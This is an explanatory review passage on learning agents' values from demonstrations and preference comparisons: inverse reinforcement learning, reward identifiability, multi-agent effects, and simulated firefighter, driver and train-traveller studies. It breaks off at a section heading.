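# Limits of Learning Agents' Values from Feedback and Demonstrations in Multi-Agent Settings

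## Learning values from behaviour and judgments, and what other agents add

Value learning means inferring what a person or a software agent cares about from how that agent behaves, or from which outcomes it judges to be better. It is an alternative to writing an agent's goals down by hand, which works for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express "a well-scrambled egg" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

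Researchers infer values mainly from demonstrations, which are records of an agent acting, and preference feedback, which consists of judgments that one course of behaviour is better than another. The standard methods for both treat the evidence as coming from a single agent. They are harder to apply to several agents, because people's values differ and agents react to one another.

A navigation app could always recommend the fastest route, but drivers also care about distance, hills, safety and scenery, and they rarely say how much of one they would give up for another. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) estimated these trade-offs from 110 million trips in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. For car journeys worldwide, their model's top-ranked route exactly matched the route people drove about 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a hand-designed rule based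 on travel time and penalties. These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, not whether it has found what drivers care about. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress this distinction in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour: "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences".

### Trajectories, policies and rewards

Most work on value learning starts from the Markov decision process, a model of one agent acting over time. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. For a driver on a road network, the states are road segments and the actions are turns. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, such as one complete drive. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state.

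The remaining part is the reward function, which gives each action in each state a number, r(s, a), and so represents what the agent wants. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected total over time,

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. For a single trip researchers often drop the discount and simply add up the rewards.

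*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two values, efficiency, scored by travel time, and sustainability, scored by fuel use. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. A highway route is a little slower but burns much less fuel, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4. She takes the highway, even though it is slower and she puts twice the weight on time. The weights have meaning only relative to the units of the scores, so if fuel use were measured in different units, the same driver's preferences would need a different ratio of weights.

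### Inverse reinforcement learning

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm starts with known behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm starts with a known reward function and searches for a good policy.

Suppose the app has a record of the driver taking the highway but no access to her weights, w₁ for efficiency and w₂ for sustainability. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability, so her choice makes sense only if 0.3 w₁ is no more than 0.8 w₂, meaning that time matters to her at most about 2.7 times as much as fuel. The true weights of 2 and 1 satisfy this condition, but so do 1 and 1, and so do 0 and 1, which would describe someone with no interest in time. Records of other trips with different trade-offs would narrow the range.

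Nobody can do this by hand when there are many states, so most algorithms use a loop. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function and computes the best policy under that guess. It then compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, and repeats. The loop takes a lot of computation because, with few exceptions, every adjustment requires solving a whole planning problem again.

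Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions are consistent with a given policy when the number of states is finite. Label the action that the policy chooses in each state as action 1, and let P₁ and Pₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action 1 and for some other action a. If R lists the reward for being in each state, the policy is optimal exactly when

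(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every alternative a. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps following the policy. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives the gain from choosing action 1 over action a, and the condition is that this gain is never negative.

A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition for any policy, because it makes all actions equally good. Any reward function that meets the condition also meets it when multiplied by a positive number. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for picking one candidate. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that they looked for a reward function that makes the demonstrated action better than the next best by as wide a margin as possible, and that they penalised large rewards to keep the answer simple. These rules are sensible, but the researchers chose them, and nothing in the demonstrations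 shows that the agent's own reward function is simple.

The ambiguity goes beyond such degenerate cases. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe an agent with three options, *a*, *b* and *c*, that always picks *a*. Any reward function that ranks *a* highest is consistent with this behaviour, however it ranks *b* and *c*. This matters when *a* is unavailable, because the behaviour doesn't show whether the agent prefers *b* or *c*.

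A subtler problem comes from what researchers call potential-based shaping. Take any reward function r, attach an arbitrary number h(s) to each state, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected h of the next state) − h(s).

The added terms give the agent h when it enters a state and take it back when it leaves, so over a whole trajectory they cancel except for the starting state's term, which the agent cannot affect. The two reward functions can therefore look very different and still lead to identical behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that this matters because the terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used to construct them. If a new one-way system means that a familiar turn now leads somewhere else, two reward functions that produced the same routes on every past trip can produce different ones.

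Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even if the data are infinite, so more data of the same kind will not settle which is right. However, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, if an agent's choices are partly random, a researcher can determine its reward up to a constant by observing it in two environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. Few real data sets include observations from two such environments.

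The explanation for a person's behaviour may also lie outside their reward function. Tran and colleagues consider a traveller who avoids a toll road. She may dislike paying, but she may also have to drop a child at school by a fixed time, lack a car, or not know about the road. The GPS record may have a gap, or other drivers may have filled the road with traffic. A sufficiently flexible reward function can fit the data in all six cases, but it then represents even a missing GPS signal as a preference.

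### Imperfect choice and maximum entropy

The account so far takes the agent to be a perfect planner. Real drivers miss turnings and try new roads, and a strict method may then find no sensible reward function under which everything they did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced perfect choice with a probability for every route:

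P(route) = exp(total reward of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a better route is exponentially more likely than a worse one. In the two-route example the highway leads by 0.2, which gives it a probability of 55%. If both weights were ten times larger the lead would be 2 and the probability 88%. The size of the rewards therefore carries information about how consistently the driver chooses. It also means that a driver who cares a great deal and a driver who merely makes few mistakes can produce the same data.

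The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. They described each route by counts of its features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the average counts in the demonstrations. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, because it adds no preference beyond what the counts require. If the demonstrated routes contain more interstate than the model predicts, fitting raises the weight on interstate, and it stops when the predicted and observed counts agree.

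They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is modest. The theory behind the method does not require the learner to find the right weights, because a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature counts does as well as the demonstrator whatever the demonstrator's actual weights are.

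Random choice removes some of the ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere no longer explains all behaviour, because it implies that all routes are equally likely, and a driver who keeps returning to the highway is evidence against it. The option that an agent picks second most often also becomes informative. The ambiguity from shaping remains, however. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (*Lecture Note*, 2026) states a theorem, due to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues, that behaviour of this kind determines the reward function only up to a number attached to each state, even for a researcher who knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

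### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce themselves. For example, most people can tell which of two attempts by a many-jointed robot looks more like a backflip, though few could steer the robot through one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods based on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

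Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a policy acts in a simulated environment, and the system selects pairs of clips from its trajectories, each one or two seconds long. A person marks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network fits a reward function to the answers while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The improved policy supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time per task. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper, Davies and colleagues, describes this approach as the central method for adapting large language models to human goals.

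The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two trajectories, then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two trajectories have total rewards of 3 and 2, the model gives a 73% probability that a person will prefer the first, since exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and 20.1 / 27.5 is about 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same result because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 95%. To fit the model, an algorithm adjusts the reward function to make people's answers as probable as possible. When the estimated totals are 3 and 2, an answer favouring the first trajectory adds little to the loss. An answer favouring the second adds about four times as much, and fitting the model to it moves the totals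 closer together or reverses their order.

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two routes to choose from. In practice, however, a person comparing two clips sees both alternatives, whereas a researcher studying demonstrations has to guess which alternatives the driver had in mind.

Both formulas imply that people almost never make mistakes when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, and assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The 73% then becomes 71%, and the predicted chance of choosing the better option never exceeds 95%, however strong the preference. How closely people's judgments follow the formula is an empirical question.

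Comparisons fill one of the gaps left by demonstrations, because a person can say directly whether b is better than c. But Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons of trajectories, like demonstrations, can only partly identify the reward function.

### When agents affect one another

One of the six reasons for avoiding the toll road was other people's traffic. A Markov decision process represents other people only as part of the environment. Suppose two commuters, Ana and Ben, each choose between a bridge and a ring road. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes if one of them uses it and 30 if both do. Each wants only to keep their own journey short. The table gives Ana's time first and Ben's second.

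| | Ben takes the bridge | Ben takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana takes the bridge** | 30, 30 | 10, 20 |
| **Ana takes the ring road** | 20, 10 | 20, 20 |

Ben has no single best route, because he should take whichever one Ana doesn't. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Ana taking the bridge and Ben the ring road is an equilibrium, because switching would lengthen Ana's trip from 10 minutes to 20 and Ben's from 20 to 30. The reverse arrangement is another. In a third, each tosses a coin every morning, which makes the bridge take 20 minutes on average, the same as the ring road.

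A Markov game extends this kind of table to behaviour over time. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state and every agent's reward can depend on all the agents' actions. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a Markov game as a collection of such tables that the agents play repeatedly. Ana and Ben might face one table on ordinary mornings and another during roadworks, and heavy use of the bridge this month could bring the roadworks forward. Discounted games with finitely many states and actions always have at least one equilibrium, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but they may have several.

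Suppose that Ana and Ben have settled into the first arrangement and a navigation company studies their trips. If it treats Ben as a lone driver with a free ten-minute bridge available, it will wrongly conclude that he dislikes the bridge, when his reward function is identical to Ana's. To infer his rewards correctly, the company has to include Ana's car in the conditions Ben faces and know what he expects her to do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that some researchers split the task into separate single-agent problems while others model an equilibrium explicitly. The explicit models have their own difficulties because interaction makes rewards even more ambiguous, as *MA-UITD* (2026) points out.

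### Three meanings of "multi-agent"

The literature uses "multi-agent" for at least three situations, and a method that handles one may be no help with another.

People may have different values, even if they never interact or know of one another. Suppose that 60 of 100 drivers prefer a quick route to a quiet one and the other 40 prefer the quiet one. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their answers gives the quick route a reward about 0.4 higher. It would give the same result for one driver who picked the quick route six times out of ten. The model represents the drivers' disagreement as noise, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward will send everyone down the quick route. Casper and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in fitting one reward function to a diverse society. They cite three studies in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only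 63% to 77% of the time.

An agent's behaviour may also depend on what other agents do, whether or not their values differ, so two agents who want the same thing may behave differently. Arora and Doshi (2021) use the example of a freeway merge, where a researcher might try to learn a driver's preferences about speed and safety from recorded trajectories. The driver's braking reflects those preferences, but also what the car beside her is doing.

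Finally, the learner may be one of the agents and influence the behaviour it learns from. When a navigation app recommends the bridge, more drivers take it, which changes journey times and then the choices the app learns from. Barnes and colleagues used trips by people who had navigation switched on, so the routes were presumably partly responses to Google's own directions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning includes the learner in the model, as a robot playing a game with a person in which both try to maximise the person's reward.

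Four limits recur in research on all three situations. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers choose the true values and generate behaviour from them. The resources needed for learning can grow quickly with the number of states, agents and possible goals. Researchers also assume a form for values, commonly a sum of rewards with fixed weights. Finally, real people may not choose, judge or answer in the way the models require.

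## Recovering known values from simulated firefighters and drivers

Researchers who estimate from a real driver's trips how much weight she gives to time or fuel cannot check their answer, because nobody knows the true weights. In a simulation, they choose the weights themselves and can compare their estimates against them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose two-route example appears above, simulated firefighters and drivers with known values and tested whether their algorithms could recover those values. The agents differ in their values but never affect one another. Each firefighter works alone, and the roads have unlimited capacity, so no driver slows another down.

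### Value groundings and value systems

To predict a driver's route from her concern for sustainability, we also need to decide what sustainability means on a road. A value grounding defines what a value means in one domain by measuring how well each behaviour serves it. The two-route example grounds sustainability in fuel use, but a planner could ground it in noise or air quality instead. Formally, a function Aᵢ gives every trajectory a score for value i, and the grounding of m values is the list (A₁, …, Aₘ). The highway route's scores are (−2.1, −1.2).

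A value system is the importance an agent gives to each value, usually written as a set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define it more exactly as the agent's ranking of all trajectories, which weights are one way to represent. Weights of 2 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so both describe the same value system. An algorithm can therefore learn weights that differ from the true ones and still be right, if both sets produce the same ranking.

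The study assumes that all agents share one grounding and that each agent adds up the scores using its own fixed weights, none of them negative. Agent j's reward function is then

Rⱼ(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

where Rᵢ(s, a) is the score of a single action for value i. Separating what values mean from how much they count makes agents comparable. If two drivers meant different things by comfort, a weight of 0.5 for each would not show that they cared about it equally.

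### Learning what each value means

The first stage learns the grounding from comparisons on one value at a time. For each pair of trajectories, an expert supplies a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first one serves the value. The number comes from putting the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, which here measures the size of the difference instead of the probability of an answer. The city route scores 0.3 higher than the highway on efficiency, so y = 0.57. On sustainability the highway scores 0.8 higher, which gives 0.69 in its favour. A neural network scores each action, and training adjusts these scores until the trajectory totals reproduce the experts' numbers.

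The experts have to give the size of the difference because the second stage adds the scores for different values together. If they reported only that the city route is faster, the network could learn efficiency scores of −5.4 and −6.3, three times the true figures, and still rank the routes correctly. For a driver with weights of 2 and 1, the city route would then total −12.8 and the highway −13.8, so the model would wrongly predict that she drives through the city. An answer of 0.57 rules out the inflated scores, because they would give 0.71.

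Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the true scores and fits the answers perfectly, its totals for the compared trajectories differ from the true totals only by a constant, so the ranking is the same. The proof requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the trajectories. If experts never compared highway routes with back streets, each group could have its own constant, and the scores would not show whether a given highway route was better than a given back street.

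The guarantee covers only trajectories in the data. Extending it to others requires a further assumption, such as that the true score is a weighted sum of p known features. Comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are then enough, so the driving simulation, with its three features, would need four. In practice nobody knows in advance whether the score has this form or which trajectories to choose, so the experiments used thousands.

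### Inferring an agent's weights

The second stage is a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in which only the weights are unknown. The algorithm runs the usual loop of guessing, planning and adjusting, and compares how often the agent and the guessed policy take each action in each state. At each step, the change in weight i is proportional to

Σ (agent's frequency − guessed policy's frequency) × Rᵢ(s, a)

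summed over all states and actions. When the two sets of frequencies match, this sum is zero for every value. The weights then stop changing, whether or not they are the agent's true weights.

### The two simulated worlds

The first world, Firefighters, comes from a proposal for training real firefighters in simulation, *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025). The researchers consulted members of the Catalan Fire Brigade and chose two values that often conflict in its work. Professionalism means following procedure, including procedures that protect the firefighter. Proximity means responding quickly to the needs of the community, even at some risk.

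A fire has broken out in a residential building. Five features describe the situation: the intensity of the fire (five levels), the number of people still inside (zero to four), whether the equipment is ready, whether the firefighter knows the state of the building, and the firefighter's health (four levels). Together they give 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. An earlier manuscript by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mentions 1,200 states and seven actions, including moving between floors, but reports the same results. The published version has five actions, with these scores:

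| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | up to 1.0, lower in a bigger fire | 1.0 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | 0.6, or 0.3 if equipment is not ready | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge of the building | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A pointless action, such as preparing equipment that is already prepared, scores −1 on both values, as does any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated. The simulated firefighters act over a horizon of 50 actions and choose each one partly at random, with better actions more likely.

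The second world, Roadworld, is a map of part of Shanghai with 714 road segments. It comes from Zhao and Liang (2022), who used it in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* to study 24,470 real taxi trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues kept the roads but replaced the taxi drivers with simulated ones, who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Each segment has scores for fuel use, discomfort and travel time, which depend on its length and the type of road. For the same length, a residential street scores 20 for fuel, 1 for discomfort and about 67 for time, while a primary road scores 12, 30 and 14. The researchers then rescaled the three scores to similar ranges. Unlike the firefighters, the drivers always take the best route for the weights they give the three values.

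### How accurately the algorithms recovered the values

The researchers generated 10,000 comparisons from 9,000 trajectories for Firefighters, and 7,000 comparisons from 2,500 trajectories for Roadworld. To include bad behaviour as well as good, they had the agents act at random 80% of the time. They then tested the learned groundings on 1,000 new pairs of trajectories by combining the scores with various known weights and checking whether the better trajectory still scored higher. It did in 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs in Firefighters, depending on the weights, and in 100% in Roadworld. They counted differences smaller than 0.04 as ties, which affected fewer than 7% of pairs.

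The second stage worked almost perfectly in Firefighters. For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 on professionalism and 0.8 on proximity, the algorithm estimated 0.201 and 0.800. Its estimates for the five other firefighters were equally close, and the learned value systems ranked at least 99.2% of test pairs correctly. These results relied on the grounding learned in the first stage, so small errors in that grounding did little harm.

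Professionalism and proximity conflict for the firefighters, so every change in the weights on these values shows in their behaviour. As the weight on professionalism rises from 0 to 1, the average professionalism score of a trajectory rises from 4.26 to 4.89 and the average proximity score falls from 3.51 to 2.91.

### Different weights, identical routes

In Roadworld, the learned policies matched the drivers' routes exactly in every repetition, apart from ties between equally good routes, but the learned weights often differed from the drivers' true weights. The table shows four of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

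| True weights | Learned weights | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the top row gives no weight to sustainability and twice as much weight to efficiency as to comfort. The algorithm instead estimates a weight of about 15% for sustainability and almost equal weights for the other two.

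Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the error to a correlation between sustainability and efficiency. Moving from a residential street to a primary road of the same length saves both fuel and time but is less comfortable. A driver who makes this choice might want to save either one. Length adds to the correlation, because driving a longer road of the same type takes more fuel and time. The algorithm can therefore move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the predicted route. In the second and third rows of the table, the total weight on the two values is within about 0.03 of the true total, but the split between them is wrong.

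Two simulated drivers with quite different values have nearly identical averages, so they seem to drive almost the same routes, and those routes reveal little about their values. The driver in the top row, who ignores sustainability, averages −6.798 for sustainability, −8.991 for comfort and −4.819 for efficiency. The driver in the bottom row, who gives all three values equal weight, averages −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819.

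Some choices would separate them. A tertiary road, one step below a secondary road, costs 7 in fuel and 50 in time, so switching to a primary road saves time but uses more fuel. There were evidently too few choices like this. The drivers also always take their best route, so their weights can change a lot before another route becomes the best. A small change in a firefighter's weights, by contrast, slightly changes the probability of every action. More trips by the same drivers on the same roads would not help, because the algorithm already reproduces all of their routes.

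Whether the learned weights count as a success for the misreported driver also depends on the measure. They score perfectly on routes, but by the study's own definition they do not represent her value system, because they get her ranking wrong for one test pair in 20. The test pairs include many wandering trajectories that she would never choose.

### When the wrong weights matter

The error is harmless for a navigation app that only has to predict this driver's routes on the existing network. Skalse and colleagues point out that, in general, the effect of such ambiguity depends on what people later use the learned reward function for.

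The error starts to matter when fuel use no longer rises and falls with travel time. Suppose the city opens a tunnel that improves a trip's efficiency score by 1 and worsens its sustainability score by 4, with no change in comfort. Under her true weights, the driver gains 0.67 and takes the tunnel. Under the learned weights, she would gain 0.447 for efficiency and lose 0.592 for sustainability, so the app would direct her to the old road. A switch to electric cars could have a similar effect because it would change how fuel cost relates to speed.

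*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves an extreme version of this for reward functions that can depend on where an action leads. Some kinds of data reveal only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Two reward functions may then be indistinguishable in the training environment, even though one of them can take any value for actions whose outcomes change in a new environment. Roadworld is less exposed to this problem because the grounding is almost exactly right and the algorithm can make errors only in three weights.

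The weights also matter when somebody wants to know the values themselves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed the method for software agents that negotiate on people's behalf, and they present explicit weights as an advantage because people can read and compare them. Such an agent might represent the misreported driver in talks about a lower speed limit that would save fuel. She would oppose any limit that slowed her down without making her more comfortable, but her agent would accept one if the gain in sustainability were more than about three times the loss in efficiency. Nobody could detect the mistake from her past routes.

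### What the simulation supplied

The simulated agents add up scores with fixed weights, as the algorithms assume. In Roadworld, the researchers gave the network the fuel, discomfort and time figures for each segment as inputs, so to learn the meaning of sustainability it only had to pick out the first of three numbers. That explains the 100% accuracy. Firefighters is a harder test because the scores follow rules that depend on the situation, and the network has to learn those rules.

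Neither test shows whether the scores capture what people mean by the values. Osman and colleagues describe evacuation as more professional when the firefighter knows the building well, but the formula Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues print for the same action subtracts 0.1 in that case. This may be a misprint, but an accuracy test could not detect a real error of this kind because it treats the supplied scores as correct.

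The researchers also used the agents' actual policies in the second stage. They calculated exactly how often each agent would take each action instead of estimating it from a limited set of trajectories, and they acknowledge that with real people they would have to estimate. Estimating could add a large error. When they sampled batches of 1,000 firefighter trajectories, the average professionalism score varied by roughly 0.04 between repetitions. That average changes by only 0.63 from one extreme set of weights to the other, so an error of 0.04 corresponds to an error of about 0.06 in the weight. With ten observed fires instead of 1,000, the error would be about ten times larger, too large to tell most of the six firefighters apart. This rough calculation uses only one of the two scores, but it suggests that the three-decimal accuracy is due in large part to having the policies.

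Real drivers would present the same difficulty. Zhao and Liang analysed trips from a fleet of 10,609 taxis, with an average of little more than two trips per taxi. That may be enough to model drivers in general, but not to recover each driver's weights.

The comparisons were also more precise than people could make them. Each gave the exact size of the difference between two trajectories of up to 50 actions, most of them random. No human expert could report that one trajectory was better to the degree of 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale such as 1 to 5 and putting the ratings into the formula. But equal ratings give 0.50 and a one-point difference gives 0.73, so even a careful expert limited to whole-number ratings could not express the city route's small lead on efficiency. The choice of scale would also affect the weights, because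 it determines how much one point on efficiency counts relative to one point on sustainability.

Finally, the simulated agents choose actions based only on their values; other factors can at most break ties. A real traveller might avoid a toll road because she has to drop off a child or does not know about the road, but no agent in Roadworld chooses a route for such reasons. Given her trips, the method would attribute the detour to her weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

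### The case for starting with simulated agents

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesize that a weighted sum of scores can reproduce the outcomes of people's moral decisions closely enough to be useful to a software agent, and they plan to test this on real cases. They do not claim that people decide by adding up scores, and they cite psychological work suggesting that quick intuitions drive most moral judgments. They accept the simplification so that a computer can calculate with values. A neural network could replace the weights and represent more complicated preferences, but people would find it much harder to interpret.

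The Roadworld results illustrate a stronger argument for simulation, which is that researchers can check the learned weights against the true ones. The researchers saw the error only because they had chosen the true weights themselves. If they had used the real taxi trips and matched every route, they would have had no reason to doubt the learned weights. They could also rule out inconsistent drivers and incomplete information about their behaviour as causes, because the simulation had neither. A method that cannot separate two values under these conditions will not do so with less data from less consistent people who face the same choices.

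We learn much less from success in such a test. The Firefighters results show that the algorithms work as intended when agents satisfy the assumptions, but not how quickly accuracy falls when they don't. To help find out, researchers could simulate firefighters whose priorities change as the fire grows, or drivers who follow habits, and measure how far the learned weights drift. Repeating the second stage with a slightly inaccurate grounding was a step in this direction, but the agents still fitted the model.

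The researchers say it is unclear how far their results extend to real data. They have tested a similar method on a real data set of one-off choices, but experiments with real data on decisions over time have not yet been done. They expect comparisons to be scarce, because experts have to make them, and conjecture that records of behaviour will be relatively easy to collect. This conjecture seems plausible for driving, but for firefighting, Osman and colleagues found behavioural data so scarce that they relied on experts to define the values. They also had not yet tried their simulator in real training.

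A single set of weights also cannot represent a driver who generally puts efficiency first but switches to sustainability in a densely populated area. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose separate weights for different contexts, but they have not tested whether an algorithm could learn the boundaries between contexts. They add that weights learned from a fixed data set will go out of date as values change, and that chance patterns or an unrepresentative choice of experts could distort the grounding.

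They also doubt that every society, especially a multicultural one, shares one grounding. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) move from individual agents to whole societies, learning a common grounding and a separate value system for each of several groups.

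## Describing a whole society's values with shared meanings and weights

Few people will supply enough choices for an algorithm to estimate their personal weights. A single set of weights for everyone needs less data but treats disagreement as noise. The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed for societies instead learns one set of weights for each group and a grounding that all the groups share. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real train travellers. The 2026 study of societies extended it to simulated firefighters and drivers who make decisions over time.

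### Sorting people into groups

The data in both studies are comparisons between two options. Each comparison records which option a person prefers overall and which one serves each value better. Unlike the experts in the single-agent study, people don't have to give the size of the difference.

The algorithm uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Starting from rough guesses at the grounding and the weights, it first moves each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's preferences. It then adjusts each group's weights to fit its new members, and adjusts the grounding to fit people's judgments about individual values. A penalty on grounding errors grows whenever the grounding becomes less accurate than it has been, which discourages the algorithm from distorting the meaning of comfort to predict more choices. Because the alternation can get stuck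 on a poor grouping, an outer loop keeps several candidate solutions and sometimes changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a group.

Three measures describe the result. Each counts how often two rankings disagree. Let dⱼ be the share of person j's pairs that two rankings order differently, and d the same share averaged over everyone's pairs. Then

coherence = 1 − average of dⱼ(shared ranking on a value, j's own ranking on that value)

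representativeness = 1 − average of dⱼ(ranking of j's group, j's own overall ranking)

conciseness = smallest d(ranking of one group, ranking of another group)

where the averages cover all people and the minimum covers all pairs of groups. If a traveller makes nine choices and her group's weights predict eight of them, she contributes 8/9 to representativeness. Conciseness is an odd name for the difference between the two most similar groups, but a low figure does mean that the description includes a group it could do without. Giving each traveller a separate group would raise representativeness and lower conciseness, so both studies optimise a ratio that combines the two.

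### Train travellers in Switzerland

The travel data come from Vrtic and Axhausen's 2002 study of tilting trains. In it, 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times, making 3,492 choices in total. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They had no record of which route each traveller thought served each value better, so they constructed these judgements from the route features. They counted the quicker route as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and a route with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. In the remaining 28% of pairs, they left the network free to score comfort in any way. The learned grounding reached a coherence of 1, which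 shows only that a network can reproduce the researchers' rules, not that the 388 travellers agree about comfort.

With a single group, the learned weights matched 80.7% of the choices and put almost all the weight on comfort, which would mean that Swiss passengers hardly care about time or money. The researchers suspect that the unconstrained 28% of pairs produced this result. The comfort network received all four route features as inputs, so in those pairs it could use time and price to predict people's choices even though its output was labeled "comfort".

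With three groups, the share of matched choices rose to 84.5%. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices matched | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

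The algorithm had no data on trip purpose, yet the time group contains well over twice the average share of business travellers, and the cost group almost twice the average share of shoppers. The pattern makes sense and appeared consistently across runs, but the numbers are small, since 16% of 38 people is about six shoppers.

The weights may also describe the trips rather than the travellers. Employers often pay for business travel, so someone who ignores the price of a business trip may be as careful with her own money as anyone else. Each person answered for only one kind of trip, so the data can't show whether a business traveller would join the cost group when she goes shopping.

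The number of groups was also not clear from the data. The algorithm used as many groups as the researchers allowed, from two to twelve. Their ratio of conciseness to error was best with two groups, but they chose three because the improvement in fit was more noticeable. Even so, using three groups instead of one fits only about a third of a choice more per traveller, out of nine choices. Some of that gain is automatic, because the algorithm puts each person in whichever group fits best.

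Another of their experiments suggests that requiring the scores to keep their assigned meanings and combine through fixed weights reduced accuracy more than disagreement between travellers did. The researchers trained a network of the same design, with one reward function and no named values, to predict the choices of all 388 travellers. It matched 96.4% of the choices. Some of this may be memorisation, because each pair of routes came from one traveller and the researchers didn't test the network on unseen choices. But they conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of a few simple values.

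### Simulated societies that act over time

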